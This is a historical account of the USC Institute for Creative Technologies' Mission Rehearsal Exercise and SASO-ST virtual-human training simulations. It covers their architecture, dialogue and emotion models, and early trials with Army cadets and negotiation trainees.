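# The Mission Rehearsal Exercise and SASO-ST: early virtual humans at the USC Institute for Creative Technologies

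## The Army's training problem and the first prototype, 1999 to 2001

Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) built the Mission Rehearsal Exercise (MRE), a simulation for training junior US Army officers, between late 1999 and 2003. The trainee stood before a large curved screen and played a lieutenant on a peacekeeping mission in Bosnia who had to decide what to do after a road accident. Life-sized computer-controlled soldiers answered questions and took orders. In its successor, Stability and Support Operations – Simulation and Training (SASO-ST), the trainee played a captain who had to persuade a doctor to move his clinic. Both used early virtual humans, which are computer-controlled characters with human bodies that perceive, speak and act in a simulated world. *Lessons Learned from Virtual Humans* (Swartout 2010), a retrospective on a decade of this work, describes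 MRE as a prototype meant to show what the technology could do. The team did not set out to write all the material that a deployable course would need.

### Why the Army turned to Hollywood

The project began with a worry that the Defense Department was falling behind the video game industry. In October 1996 the National Research Council held a workshop for people from defence simulation and entertainment, and its report followed in 1997. Zyda, who chaired the committee that wrote the report, recalls in *Serious Games and Their Role in Defense Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis* that it shocked the Defense Department, which had always thought of itself as the technology leader, to learn that video game companies had better visual systems than its own contractors. Early in 1999 the Army's chief scientist asked Zyda to draft an operating plan and research agenda for a new organisation. That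 August the Army gave USC a five-year, $45 million contract to set up the Institute for Creative Technologies, according to Nextgov's *Army turns to Hollywood for realism* (2000).

The complaint was about stories as well as graphics. In *Entertainment Technology and Virtual Environments for Training and Education*, Macedonia, of the Army's simulation command, and Rosenbloom, of USC, described the stories in military simulations as shallow. A typical story was a background briefing plus a list of events, and a typical character was a role with some scripted behaviours. They argued that this material could prompt trainees to make the right kinds of decision but could not stir strong emotion. Emotion changes how people read a situation and what they choose, and screenwriters knew how to evoke it. The official mandate was better training, but the sponsors' unofficial instruction, according to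 the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *This Department of Defense UARC Builds Holodeck-Style Innovations* (2024), was "Go build the holodeck!", a reference to the room in *Star Trek* that simulates whole places and the people in them.

After the cold war the Army did more peacekeeping and disaster relief, which put young officers among civilians, crowds and television crews. *Toward the Holodeck*, the 2001 conference paper by Swartout, Hill and colleagues on the first prototype, describes the training the Army already had for this work. The Army staged live exercises in mock villages, with actors as the villagers, but these were expensive and hard to adapt to a new crisis because somebody had to build the sets and train the actors. It had also used computer simulators for years, but almost all of them simulated vehicles such as tanks and helicopters. Very little existed for a soldier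 on foot who had to make a hard decision, and MRE was meant to fill that gap.

Swartout, then the institute's technical director, told Nextgov that a simulator for a given crisis often took six months to develop, by which time the crisis was usually over. The institute's library had only one town in 2001, and he wanted a large collection of places from around the world where trainers could place characters from other scenarios.

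### The accident

Larry Tuch wrote the script, and a retired brigadier general, Pat O'Neal, was among those who advised on Army procedure. In it, the lieutenant rides towards a Bosnian town in the passenger seat of a Humvee. He expects to meet his platoon there and go on to another part of town, where an angry crowd has surrounded a weapons inspection team. He rounds a corner and finds that one of the platoon's vehicles has collided with a civilian car. A boy lies hurt in the street, and his mother rocks beside him, moaning and murmuring in Serbo-Croatian. The platoon sergeant reports that the car shot out of a side street and the Army driver never saw it coming. The driver has a cracked rib, but the boy is much worse, and the medic wants a medevac, an evacuation by helicopter, as soon as possible.

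The lieutenant needs soldiers to secure a landing zone for a helicopter, but the inspection team needs them too, and he keeps hearing urgent radio calls, explosions and gunfire from downtown. He can drive on and risk the boy's life, stay and leave the team in danger, or split the platoon, in which case he must decide how. Meanwhile, local people gather around the accident and a TV cameraman starts filming. The lieutenant can question the sergeant and the medic, ask for suggestions, and give orders, which the sergeant carries out through four squads. The exercise ends with a glowing or scathing television news story about the results of his decisions.

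In the version Swartout recounts, the sergeant warns against splitting the force, much as a real platoon sergeant coaches a new lieutenant, and he turns out to be right. The medevac goes smoothly if the platoon stays together, but sending a squad ahead leaves too few soldiers to clear the landing zone, and the boy waits much longer for his helicopter.

### Steve, Soar and the plan behind the characters

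The team built the main characters by extending Steve (Soar Training Expert for Virtual Environments), an animated tutor that USC's Information Sciences Institute had developed for the Office of Naval Research. *Animated Agents for Procedural Training in Virtual Reality* (Rickel and Johnson, 1999) describes how Steve demonstrated physical tasks in a simulated workplace he shared with the student, watched the student practise them, and helped when needed. One lesson, which Swartout later showed to a reporter for Pacific Standard's *Counterinsurgency Training by ‘Virtual Human’*, covered how to use a compressor on a Navy ship.

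Steve in turn ran on Soar, a general architecture for building intelligent agents. A Soar program consists of if-then rules that all read from and write to one shared working memory. A speech rule can therefore use a fact that a planning rule has just stored, without any special connection between the two. This suited the researchers, who planned to keep adding abilities to the same characters.

What Steve knew about a job was separate from how he reasoned about it. Rickel, Gratch and colleagues (2001), in *Steve Goes to Bosnia*, explain that moving him to a new setting meant giving him a description of the objects there and of the tasks to perform. Each task description has three parts:

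- steps, each of which is either a basic action or a smaller task with steps of its own;
- ordering constraints, which fix which steps must come before which;
- causal links, each of which records that one step achieves a goal that a later step needs before it can begin, or that completes the task.

*Simulation Meets Hollywood*, by Swartout, Gratch and colleagues, gives an example of a causal link from the medevac. The plan includes marking the landing zone with smoke and landing the helicopter. An ordering constraint puts the smoke first, and the causal link records the reason, which is that the smoke lets the pilot see the zone and the pilot must see it to land. If somebody puts the smoke out before the helicopter arrives, a plain checklist still shows the marking step as done. A character with the causal link can work backwards from the landing, find that a condition it depends on no longer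 holds, and put the marking step back into the plan. In this way, a Steve character could construct a plan from whatever state the world was in and repair it after a surprise, while a scripted character could only carry on with its script.

Steve was still a poor actor. He had no legs and floated from place to place, and his lips did not move in time with his speech. He understood only phrases that a programmer had entered one by one. He also had no emotions. Rickel and colleagues considered this a fault in a teammate as well as in a teacher, because soldiers have to learn how colleagues behave under stress. He was omniscient, because the simulator sent him every relevant change in the world, wherever he was standing or looking. The 2001 prototype gave the characters proper bodies and gave one of them emotions, but left the other faults largely uncorrected.

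### The theatre and its cast

The trainee faced a curved screen, 8.75 feet tall and just over 31 feet long, that filled 150 degrees of the field of view. Three projectors displayed images that a Silicon Graphics computer with sixteen processors generated in real time. The 10.2 sound system had ten channels of audio plus two for low frequencies. Three of the ten played from the front, two from the sides, two from above and three from behind, so the sound of a helicopter could pass overhead. The sound designers had mixed the recordings in advance, using up to 64 parallel tracks for a single effect, and an operator or one of the characters triggered each recording during a run.

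Swartout and colleagues borrowed a principle from film-making to design the characters. They point out that the engine room in the film *Titanic* combines live actors, machinery from a much smaller ship and a model a few feet high, and that it works as long as nobody notices the joins. They likewise made each character only as complex as its role required.

The crowd and the four squads were scripted extras. They played back recorded human movements when something in the simulation triggered them, and they could not perceive anything or be interrupted. The sergeant and the medic, the two characters the lieutenant talked with, were Steve characters because they had to deal with him directly and handle unscripted events. The mother was also a Steve character, with an early model of emotion added. The model derived her feelings from how her plans were going, so her distress rose and fell with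 events around her and influenced what she did next.

The team chose the voices by the same logic. Recordings sounded human but limited a character to lines recorded in advance, while speech synthesisers could produce any line but usually sounded artificial in 2001. The mother had a recorded voice because her part depended on feeling. The medic and the minor characters also had recorded voices, and GCN's *Army enlists Hollywood for some training help* (2001) describes the plan to have actors record several lines so that a character could respond in different ways. Only the sergeant had a synthetic voice. He was the trainee's main point of contact and would have to answer the widest range of remarks as the system grew, and his part called for little emotion. The team worried that a robotic sergeant would jar among human voices, and searched at length before settling on an AT&T synthesiser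 that blended in well enough.

Much of this flexibility was for later use. The speech recogniser picked out key words and phrases from a small fixed set, which the lieutenant had to keep to, and the character replied with the most suitable line it had. According to a footnote in *Toward the Holodeck*, the recogniser worked only in the room near the computer, because the theatre still lacked the necessary serial connections. So in the spring of 2001, nobody had yet used it to talk to the sergeant on the big screen. A human operator triggered the explosions and radio calls. The team planned to add real language understanding within the year.

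### StoryNet: how much freedom to give the trainee

An author can build a story towards a climax by controlling the order of events, but a trainee who is free to do anything may never reach the dilemma the exercise is meant to teach. The first prototype avoided this problem by offering so few options that trainees could not stray far. For the larger version they planned, Swartout and colleagues were exploring a design called StoryNet, which divides a scenario into nodes and links. In a node, the trainee acts freely within a confined situation built around a task to learn or a decision to make. A link is a fixed sequence of events that the trainee can only watch, and it shows the result of the last node or sets up the next one. Each link has gating conditions that must be met before the story can move along it. The trainee never sees these conditions, because an obvious branching point, like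 those in a choose-your-own-adventure book, would spoil the illusion.

They sketched part of the accident scenario in this form, and one path runs roughly as follows. The drive to the meeting point and the discovery of the wreck form a link, during which the lieutenant has no control over events. He then enters a node where he must decide whether to treat the boy, and he can question the sergeant and the medic freely. Deciding to help meets the hidden condition on one of the outgoing links, in which the platoon downtown radios to ask where he is and there is an explosion in town. In the next node he must decide whether to split his force, and he sends a squad ahead. This leads to a node where he has to secure the area and set up the medevac with his remaining soldiers. The link out of that node shows a delayed evacuation. If he had kept the platoon together, he would have met a different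 condition and seen the evacuation succeed.

The team also planned a director, a software agent that would monitor the exercise and make sure the trainee had the intended experiences. If he got stuck on a task, the director could open a link, move him on, and mark the task for the after-action review, the Army's structured discussion after an exercise of what happened, why, and how to do better. Macedonia and Rosenbloom had imagined a director with more freedom to intervene. In their example, soldiers in a foreign city must judge whether a burst of noise is an attack or a wedding party with firecrackers, and if they fail to notice it, the director makes the party louder until they do. StoryNet would have limited the director to links the writer had already written, which would keep its interventions consistent with the story. The drawbacks were that the trainee would lose control whenever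 a link was running, and the writer would have to foresee every consequence worth showing. Both StoryNet and its director were still designs in 2001.

### What the builders learned, and how audiences reacted

The engineers had expected trouble integrating so many pieces of software, but not that the content would need a team about as large as their own, with a writer, an art director, actors and animators, or that it would bring similar integration problems. The engineering and content teams also delayed each other. Nobody could fully test the emotion software until the animators had made expressive movements for the characters. The script called for soldiers to climb into a Humvee and drive off, which was so hard to animate that the writers moved it out of view. The casual approach to version control that usually works for a research project failed at this scale, and several times the team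 spent a long time hunting for errors caused only by mismatched software versions. Swartout and colleagues concluded that they had to be far more systematic with both software and content.

The institute first showed the system in September 2000, and several hundred Army personnel and members of the public had seen it by the time *Toward the Holodeck* appeared. Officers leaving the theatre said things like "I've been there. This is almost too real." Some people who had lived through similar situations were visibly affected. In USC Viterbi's *Here Comes the Holodeck* (2001), Swartout attributed this to all the elements working together rather than to any single one.

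*Steve Goes to Bosnia* notes in its acknowledgements that Trevor Hawkins, a member of the team, played the lieutenant at the institute's grand opening while a colleague triggered the events, so the guests were watching someone else command. Their comments are good evidence that the scene was convincing, especially when they came from people who had served in such places. They are weak evidence for Swartout's explanation, because the team reported no trial that left out the sound, the story or the emotional mother. They are not evidence that the exercise worked as training. The whole design rested on what Swartout and colleagues called an assumption, that people learn by making decisions in a stressful and confusing situation, and nobody had yet measured whether a lieutenant learned anything from this one.

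## How the virtual soldiers reasoned, spoke and felt, and how cadets fared with them, 2001 to 2004

The sergeant in the 2001 prototype matched a few key phrases to stock replies. Over the next three years the team gave him a working command of language, limits on what he could see and hear, and a model of emotion. Army cadets tried him out in 2003. In *Toward Virtual Humans*, Swartout, Gratch and colleagues describe the system as it stood in 2004. They trace one order, "secure the area", from the lieutenant's microphone to the squads moving into position, a process that involves nearly every part of the system.

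### One order, from the microphone to the squads

A speech recogniser first turned the lieutenant's words into text. It had a vocabulary of a few hundred words and a grammar that covered 16,000 distinct utterances. *Virtual Humans in the Mission Rehearsal Exercise System*, by Hill, Gratch and colleagues, describes an earlier version that covered only several thousand. The recogniser passed on its single best guess and signalled when the trainee started or stopped talking, so that the characters could time their glances and replies.

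A semantic parser then converted the text into a frame, a short list of labelled slots. *Negotiation over Tasks in Hybrid Human-Agent Teams for Simulation-Based Training* (Traum, Rickel and colleagues, 2003) gives the frame for this task. The agent is the sergeant, the event is "secure", and the patient (the thing acted on) is the assembly area. The sergeant's task model, his explicit record of possible steps and their effects, held a similar frame for every step and every relevant state of the world. The lieutenant's words matched a stored frame if the slots filled in both had the same values, and either frame could leave slots empty. "Secure the assembly area", "secure the area" and, once somebody had mentioned the area, "secure it" therefore all led to the same task. A question about whether the area was secure led to the stored state instead.

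The program also had to identify each utterance's dialogue act, the linguists' term for what a speaker does by saying something, such as giving an order or making a request. It kept a record of the conversation, called an information state, which each dialogue act changed according to fixed rules. An order from the lieutenant, as the sergeant's superior, committed the lieutenant to the task, authorised it, and obliged the sergeant to carry it out. A request only obliged the hearer to consider it and respond, and a suggestion created no obligation. An assertion committed the speaker to a claim but did not automatically change what the hearer believed, so the model allowed for people who did not mean what they said. None of these effects applied until the hearer had shown that he understood.

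The sergeant already considered securing the area the right next step, so he answered "Yes sir", which committed him to it. The task needed other people, and he had to get their attention before he could brief them. He called "Squad leaders listen up!", told them he wanted 360-degree security, and assigned their sectors by clock position, starting with "1st squad take 12-4". The squad leaders did not reply in words. The program treated their soldiers' movement as evidence that the leaders had heard, understood and accepted the order.

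Traum's *Ideas on Multi-layer Dialogue Management for Multi-party, Multi-conversation, Multi-modal Communication* reproduces the original script for the scene, in which the sergeant raises an arm, looks around, and then looks and gestures at each squad leader in turn. The running system had to generate such movements itself. It planned a sentence, added gestures, head movements and eyebrow lifts, and used a program called BEAT to synchronise them with the synthesised voice. A character that was still composing a reply looked away from the trainee, as people do when they are about to speak. The system typically took no more than 3 seconds from recognising the trainee's words to producing the reply.

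This order involved two conversations, one between the lieutenant and the sergeant and one between the sergeant and his squad leaders, and the lieutenant might also be on the radio. Traum handled this by dividing the information state into layers, which separately recorded who could reach whom by voice or radio, what each character was attending to, who belonged to each conversation and whose turn it was, what obligations people had taken on, and how far they had got in negotiating a task. A few words could change several layers at once. When the sergeant said "Yes sir", he took the turn, showed that he had understood, and accepted the order.

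Almost all of this ran on Soar and used its shared working memory. The exceptions were the recogniser, the parser, the speech synthesiser and the software that synchronised voice with gesture, which the team had built on existing programs and did not want to rewrite. Soar's rules could propose many small operations at once, such as updating a belief, repairing a plan or answering a question, and Soar then chose one. Speaking therefore competed with everything else a character might do next. Because the memory was shared, Swartout and colleagues did not have to decide in advance which components would need each other's results.

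Unlike Steve, the characters were also not omniscient. Hill and colleagues limited their vision to 190 degrees across and 90 degrees up and down, with less detail for objects away from the centre of attention. They also estimated how loud each sound was at each listener's position, so a helicopter overhead could drown out a person speaking a few feet away. The sergeant could hear a vehicle behind him, look over his shoulder, see that it was his lieutenant and get up to meet him.

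### When the sergeant disagreed, or the lieutenant said nothing

In the task model, each step had a person responsible for it and, where rank mattered, a person with authority over it. The responsible person was not supposed to act until the one with authority had approved. For example, the sergeant was responsible for securing the area under the lieutenant's authority, and a squad leader was responsible for each sector under the sergeant's. The same rules could therefore apply to orders at any level of the platoon.

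An order obliged the sergeant to respond, but he first checked how the task fitted his own plan. In one example from Traum and colleagues, the lieutenant orders him to secure a landing zone before anyone has secured the assembly area. The sergeant intends to secure the landing zone, but it is too early, so he proposes securing the assembly area first. The lieutenant agrees and gives that order. Once the assembly area is secure, the sergeant goes on to the landing zone without asking again, because the lieutenant never withdrew the earlier order.

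In the other example, the lieutenant orders two squads forward. The sergeant compares the options by expected utility, which weighs how good or bad each outcome is by how likely it is. He calls the order a bad idea because they should not split their forces, and proposes sending one squad to scout the route. The lieutenant repeats the order. The sergeant has now made his case to a superior, so he says "Against my recommendation sir" and sends the squads. His objection was meant both to persuade the lieutenant and to teach him what an officer should consider. However, it came from a simple template that produced an assessment and one main reason, and Traum and colleagues said they were only beginning to work on real argument.

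A trainee who did not know what to do posed the opposite problem, because a sergeant who only answered would leave him stuck. Traum, Swartout and colleagues, in *A Virtual Human Dialogue Model for Non-Team Interaction*, describe the remedy. The sergeant could take the initiative after too long a silence, after too many misunderstandings, after a run of irrelevant remarks, or when a human controller told him to. He then raised the next item on his agenda in increasingly direct ways:

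1. He hinted, by mentioning a goal that nobody had yet met or a condition that now made the action possible.
2. He suggested the action.
3. He asked permission to perform it.
4. He performed it, unless the lieutenant had specifically forbidden it.

The last step let a subordinate act without waiting for the usual authorisation. This kept the exercise moving, but the platoon could then do the right thing with very little input from its lieutenant, which affects how the cadets' results can be interpreted.

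### Emotion read off the plan

In 2001 only the mother had emotions. The team then gave its main characters an emotion model called EMA, named after the psychologist Richard Lazarus's book *Emotion and Adaptation*. *A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*, by Gratch and Marsella, describes the model in full. It follows appraisal theory, which holds that a person's emotional response to an event depends on how the event affects what they want. Some earlier programs needed special rules for every setting, such as a rule that football fans are pleased when their team scores. EMA used the characters' existing plans. These recorded which events helped or blocked which goals, so the emotion rules did not have to mention Bosnia or helicopters.

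For each significant event, EMA filled in a set of appraisal variables. Desirability came from a value between −100 and 100 that the character attached to the outcome, and likelihood was the outcome's probability. Other variables recorded who deserved credit or blame, whether anyone could reverse the outcome, and whether it might change by itself. Simple rules then assigned an emotion:

| Appraisal | Emotion |
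|---|---|
| Desirable, not yet certain | Hope |
| Desirable, certain | Joy |
| Undesirable, not yet certain | Fear |
| Undesirable, certain | Distress |
| Undesirable, and somebody is to blame | Anger |
| Undesirable for another person, and the character is to blame | Guilt |

An emotion's intensity was the absolute value of desirability multiplied by likelihood. Gratch and Marsella give the example of a doctor who assigns a value of −100 to hastening a young patient's death. The patient's mother approves morphine, which the doctor believes has a 90% chance of hastening the death, so the intensity is 90. An outcome could also take its value from later outcomes. In the Mission Rehearsal Exercise, a threat to the landing zone distressed the sergeant because the helicopter needed it to evacuate the injured boy.

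Coping ran the same process in reverse. It started from a strong emotion, found the entries that had produced it, and changed one of them. A character could plan to remove a threat (problem-focused coping) or change its own beliefs, goals or attention (emotion-focused coping). Denial, for example, lowered a probability. If the doctor's estimate fell from 90% to 60%, the intensity would fall from 90 to 60. EMA made such changes in small steps and reversed them if events contradicted them, so that a character could not dismiss a problem at will.

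When the lieutenant asked about the accident, the sergeant might at first show guilt, since one of his platoon's vehicles had hit the car. If he coped by shifting responsibility to the mother, the blame entry changed, and the same rules that had produced guilt now produced anger. His guilty expression gave way to an angry face, a shake of the head and a dismissive wave towards her. His wording changed too, from "there was an accident" to "they rammed into us". The language generator represented the attitude he wanted to convey and the slant of each candidate sentence as points in a space, then picked the sentence closest to that attitude.

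This had a training purpose, because an officer has to recognise when stress is affecting a subordinate's advice. However, the model assigned blame crudely, to whoever had performed the action. It did not account for whether that person had intended or foreseen the harm, which is much of what people argue about after a road accident.

Swartout and colleagues give the question "What happened here?" as their best example of the benefit of joining the parts together. The question could have referred to several recent events, since the soldiers had assembled, a crowd had formed and the lieutenant had driven up. A common rule of thumb in language software is to assume that a vague question refers to the most recent event, in which case the sergeant would have replied, "Well, you just drove up, sir." Because his emotions were in the same working memory as his language rules, the program could instead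 choose the event that upset him most, and he described the accident.

A programmer could have produced the same answer with one line of code linking this question to the accident. The emotional rule is better only if it also picks the right event for other questions and in other scenarios, and Swartout and colleagues do not report how often it did. Gratch and Marsella, more modestly, accept that other mechanisms could produce similar effects, but argue that using a single mechanism for all of them makes the system simpler to design.

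### The cadets

By 2004 the sergeant was programmed with about 40 tasks and about 150 properties of the world. A trainee could talk to him freely, without the fixed decision points of a branching story, and reach one of four endings. In practice, the sergeant's programmed knowledge limited what the trainee could do. The language software could represent hundreds of other actions that he could not perform.

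Gratch and Marsella report that fifteen cadets from West Point and the Reserve Officers' Training Corps had tried the system, and that a majority rated the characters' behaviour as quite natural. They give no figures for the ratings and no comparison with characters without emotions. They also report that in early trials, slow speech software sometimes caused long pauses before a reply, which trainees took for emotional turmoil, wondering what the character was hiding. People were evidently ready to see feeling in the characters whether or not the model had produced it, so a rating of "natural" is weak evidence that EMA was responsible.

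Traum, Robinson and Stephan's *Evaluation of multi-party virtual reality dialogue interaction* provides the only detailed figures on the conversations. It compares three dialogues from March 2003, when the system was still a demonstration, with three from that December. Coders listed every task that came up in each dialogue and noted whether the participants resolved it and whether it lay outside the characters' task model. The F-score for speech recognition runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the recogniser misses words or reports words that nobody said.

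| Dialogue | Tasks attempted | Resolved | Outside the task model | Speech recognition (F-score) | Appropriateness (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, first | 11 | 2 | 5 | 0.21 | −25 |
| March, second | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0.36 | −8.5 |
| March, third | 16 | 4 | 6 | 0.30 | −18 |
| December, first | 12 | 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 16 |
| December, second | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.62 | 83 |
| December, third | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0.74 | 93.5 |

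In total, the March trainees resolved 7 of 35 tasks and the December trainees 13 of 29. Excluding tasks that the characters could not have performed, the figures are 7 of 21 and 13 of 20. But the December dialogues varied widely, and the first resolved a smaller share of its tasks than the third March dialogue. The parser's scores also overlapped, ranging from 0.48 to 0.60 in March and from 0.38 to 0.73 in December, so the clearest technical gain was in speech recognition.

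The last column measures whether the characters responded sensibly. A trainee's utterance earned 1 point if somebody answered it or it needed no answer, and lost 2 if the characters wrongly ignored it. A character earned 3 points for an appropriate new initiative, 2 for an appropriate reply and half a point for an appropriate continuation. A filled pause such as "uh" scored nothing, a request for clarification lost half a point, and an inappropriate utterance lost 1. Four coders agreed closely on the categories, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.9, even though one had only read the manual.

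A passage from the published transcript shows how the points add up. The lieutenant asks whether the landing zone is secure (1), and the sergeant says it is (2) and adds that the platoon in Celic needs help (3). The lieutenant tells him to send help (1). The sergeant replies "move what" (−0.5), the lieutenant specifies the second squad (1), and the sergeant calls this a bad idea (−1). The seven utterances total 6.5. Shortly before, the lieutenant had asked what they should do (1), and the sergeant had answered that it was not his responsibility (−1) and then that he did not know (−1). That useless exchange scores −1, while silence would have scored −2. Traum and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and had not yet checked them against people's overall judgements of a conversation.

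In the same transcript, the sergeant rejects the second squad without giving a reason and eventually suggests the fourth. The lieutenant says "send fourth squad", the sergeant says "yes sir", and the coders record the task as resolved. The conversation did succeed, but the lieutenant has only repeated the sergeant's suggestion.

The team changed two things between March and December, which complicates the comparison. The new recogniser used data from earlier tests to estimate how likely each word was to follow the one before it. Some of those tests were Wizard of Oz trials, in which a hidden person did part of the system's work. The sergeant could also now take the initiative, which in March he had left entirely to the trainee. Either change could have raised the number of resolved tasks, but six dialogues are too few to separate their effects or to rule out that the December trainees were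 better at the exercise.

*Issues in corpus development for multi-party multi-modal task-oriented dialogue*, by Robinson, Martinovski and colleagues, describes a corpus of nearly five hours of trainees talking with the characters, recorded in these and other sessions. On average, trainees spoke 410 of the 760 words in a March dialogue but only 192 of 541 in December, which is consistent with the sergeant having started to lead. The 22 human speakers used only 466 different words between them, and by the latest sessions almost no new ones were appearing. A speech recogniser trained on earlier sessions could therefore do well in this scenario but might not in another. The trainees also said "er", "uh" or "um" about an eighth as often as people do in ordinary British conversation. Robinson and colleagues interpret this as controlled, careful speech, which is not how a lieutenant would be expected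 to talk in an emergency.

Evaluations of learning, story and immersion were planned but not yet done. Traum and colleagues pointed out that trainees may learn more from a difficulty than from an easy success, and that an unhelpful character might push them to think for themselves. On that view, neither the number of resolved tasks nor the appropriateness score measures what the cadets learned.

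## SASO-ST and the doctor who had to be persuaded, 2004 to 2007

The sergeant in MRE could object to an order, but he never wanted a different result from the lieutenant. According to Traum and colleagues, the software was built on the assumption that the people in a conversation shared final goals, held known roles in one institution, and trusted each other's abilities and honesty. They could therefore disagree only about methods. The software could not represent a character who refused to discuss a subject or who wanted something that was bad for the other side. An officer dealing with local civilians cannot count on any of these assumptions. A civilian doctor does not take orders from him, may want something else, and has no particular reason to believe him.

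SASO-ST ran from 2004 to 2007, according to the Natural Language Dialogue group's *SASO-ST* project page. It built its character on the MRE software and removed these assumptions. *Teaching Negotiation Skills through Practice and Reflection with Virtual Humans* (Core, Traum and colleagues, 2006) describes the scenario. The trainee plays a captain whose unit is planning an operation that could damage a nearby clinic. A virtual human, Doctor Perez, runs the clinic for a medical relief organisation and does not want to move it. The captain has to persuade him, ideally without force or threats and without revealing the operation, so the captain cannot give the best reason for moving.

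Negotiation courses usually taught this skill through role-play. An instructor played the other party and stepped out of character to explain what had gone wrong. Core and colleagues considered this very effective but time-consuming for instructors.

### Avoid, attack or negotiate

To find out how a doctor might behave, the team asked one person to play the captain and another to play the doctor. Each received short instructions with different background information, goals and resources, and they could then negotiate as they liked. The researchers interpreted these sessions using three orientations from social science research on conflict:

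- **Avoidance** means trying not to negotiate at all. One doctor asked why the captain did not cancel his battle, and kept him on the subject of the military's plans for more than ten turns.
- **A distributive orientation** treats the negotiation as a contest that one side wins and the other loses. Another doctor disputed the basic facts and said, "I'm not in danger."
- **An integrative orientation** looks for a result that benefits both sides. A third doctor accepted that the clinic was in danger and offered to move in return for medical supplies.

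The team then wrote a strategy for each orientation.

| Strategy | When the doctor adopts it | When he drops it | How he behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid (avoidance) | The negotiation is undesirable, but he can escape it | It starts to look useful, or he can no longer escape it | Changes the subject, does not even dispute claims about the move, and crosses his arms |
| Attack (distributive) | He cannot escape the negotiation, and the proposal is undesirable | The negotiation becomes desirable, or avoiding or defending would pay better | Points out flaws in the proposal or attacks the captain personally, with his hands on his hips |
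| Negotiate (integrative) | He expects a better outcome with a negotiation than without one | Its expected value falls below a threshold, or the negotiation is complete | Bargains and solves problems, with his arms relaxed at his sides |

The doctor could raise the lack of supplies at the new site under two strategies, as a reason to refuse when attacking or as a problem for him and the captain to solve when negotiating. His objections came from his task model, which recorded what a move required and what harm it might do. He raised the most important objections first and preferred new ones to repeated ones. If he had none, he questioned the captain's motives.

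To decide when the doctor should switch strategies, the team treated the negotiation itself as a step in his plans, so that EMA, the emotion model from MRE, could appraise it like any other event. Once the captain raised the move, the program added this step and gave it two totals, one for the strongly undesirable effects of moving and one for the strongly desirable effects. The captain could change these totals. For example, the doctor believed that the new site lacked the supplies he needed to treat patients. If the captain promised supplies and the doctor believed him, that undesirable effect no longer counted.

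The program also estimated how likely the negotiation was to succeed, and raised the estimate if the captain kept returning to the subject, a rule Core and colleagues call a simple heuristic. At first the drawbacks outweighed the benefits and success seemed unlikely, so the doctor felt mild fear and avoided the topic. If the captain persisted without offering anything, the doctor could no longer expect the subject to go away, so he became angry and switched from avoidance to verbal attack. If the captain made concessions that raised the benefits, the doctor felt hope and began to negotiate.

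### What made the doctor trust the captain

MRE already kept what a speaker claimed separate from what the hearer believed, but the distinction seldom mattered because its teammates trusted each other. The doctor in SASO-ST needed it, because a captain might promise supplies he did not intend to send or deny an attack he was about to launch. The program recorded the promise or denial as the captain's commitment, then used the doctor's trust in him to decide whether the doctor should believe it.

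Trust was a linear combination of three quantities, which means that the program multiplied each by a fixed weight and added the results:

Trust = *a* × solidarity + *b* × credibility + *c* × familiarity

Solidarity measured shared goals. It rose when the captain asserted or demanded something that fitted the doctor's goals, and fell when he expressed contrary goals. Credibility rose when the captain's claims agreed with the doctor's beliefs and fell when his claims contradicted those beliefs. Familiarity measured politeness, and remarks such as "nice to meet you" raised it. Neither Core and colleagues nor Traum and colleagues give the weights, so their transcripts show the direction of each change in trust but not its size.

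Credibility depended only on whether the captain's claims matched what the doctor already believed, not on whether they were true. The captain could therefore lose credibility by giving an accurate warning, and would gain it by telling a lie that confirmed the doctor's opinions.

### Two conversations with Doctor Perez

*Virtual Humans for non-team interaction training*, a July 2005 workshop paper by Traum, Swartout and colleagues, contrasts a captain who fails with one who succeeds. The table combines their account with the fuller notes on strategy they published later.

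| Point in the conversation | Captain who fails | Captain who succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Says hello and announces orders to move the clinic | Introduces himself and says it is nice to meet the doctor (familiarity rises), then offers to "assist" with a move to somewhere safer |
| The doctor asks if he wants to move the clinic | Says yes (solidarity falls); the doctor starts to **avoid** | Says yes (solidarity falls); the doctor starts to **avoid** |
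| The doctor talks about the suffering around him | Says the clinic is unsafe and the Army cannot protect it (credibility falls) | Says the same (credibility falls) |
| The doctor asks if he is going to attack | Says yes (solidarity falls) | Says he cannot disclose more, but staying will be a problem (no change marked) |
| The doctor's next response | Asks for supplies, then starts to **attack** and says his patients are too ill to move | Blames American bombs for killing people |
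| The captain's reply | Insists that moving now is very important (solidarity falls) | Says the Army is trying to help these people too (solidarity rises); the doctor starts to **attack** |
| Outcome | The doctor calls him the threat, refuses and leaves | The captain offers transport, local movers and supplies (solidarity rises each time); the doctor starts to **negotiate** and agrees to move in return for antibiotics and plasma |

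The first captain talks as he might to a subordinate, stating his purpose and answering questions directly. His warning about safety is true, but the doctor does not believe it, so the captain loses credibility. The program then searches for something that could make the warning true. The doctor's task model includes an attack by the captain as a possible action, which would endanger the patients, so the doctor asks about it.

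The captain has no good direct answer to that question. Saying yes would reveal the operation and show that he plans to do something the doctor opposes, while saying no would be a lie that loses him credibility if the doctor finds out. The second captain evades the question by saying that he cannot disclose more. In the dialogue model, a question obliges the hearer to address it, and his reply partly meets that obligation without committing him to either answer. He can still build trust, and he does so with his next remark.

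A real doctor might well have taken this evasion as a yes, especially since the captain adds that staying will be a problem. But the rules for trust were based on what the captain asserted or demanded, and he had not said he would attack. The exercise therefore rewarded careful wording that might not have worked on a person.

The doctor also used evasion. The team had added a dialogue act for it because changing the subject lets a speaker avoid both a flat refusal, which commits him to a position and can offend, and a promise to discuss the matter later, which commits him to returning to it.

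In the successful conversation, the doctor starts to attack just after his trust has risen. This is progress, because he has stopped changing the subject and begun to name problems that the captain can solve. But he does not name all of them. When the captain offers Army transport, the doctor repeats that he cannot move so many patients. He drops this objection only when the captain suggests that local people do the moving. This is because, in his task model, he must stay neutral to run a clinic and would lose his neutrality if the Americans moved it. He never mentions neutrality, so the captain could have found the solution by luck.

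Traum and colleagues describe these as two of many possible conversations, because chance influenced some of the doctor's choices. They also think the successful captain could have done better by spending more time building a relationship and addressing the doctor's concerns first.

### How more than 50 people fared

By the time Traum and colleagues described the trials, more than 50 people had played the captain, most of them in several conversations. Most failed to convince the doctor in their first session but generally succeeded in the next, after a little advice on negotiating, such as building trust before arguing. The researchers had not yet fully analysed the data and gave no success rates.

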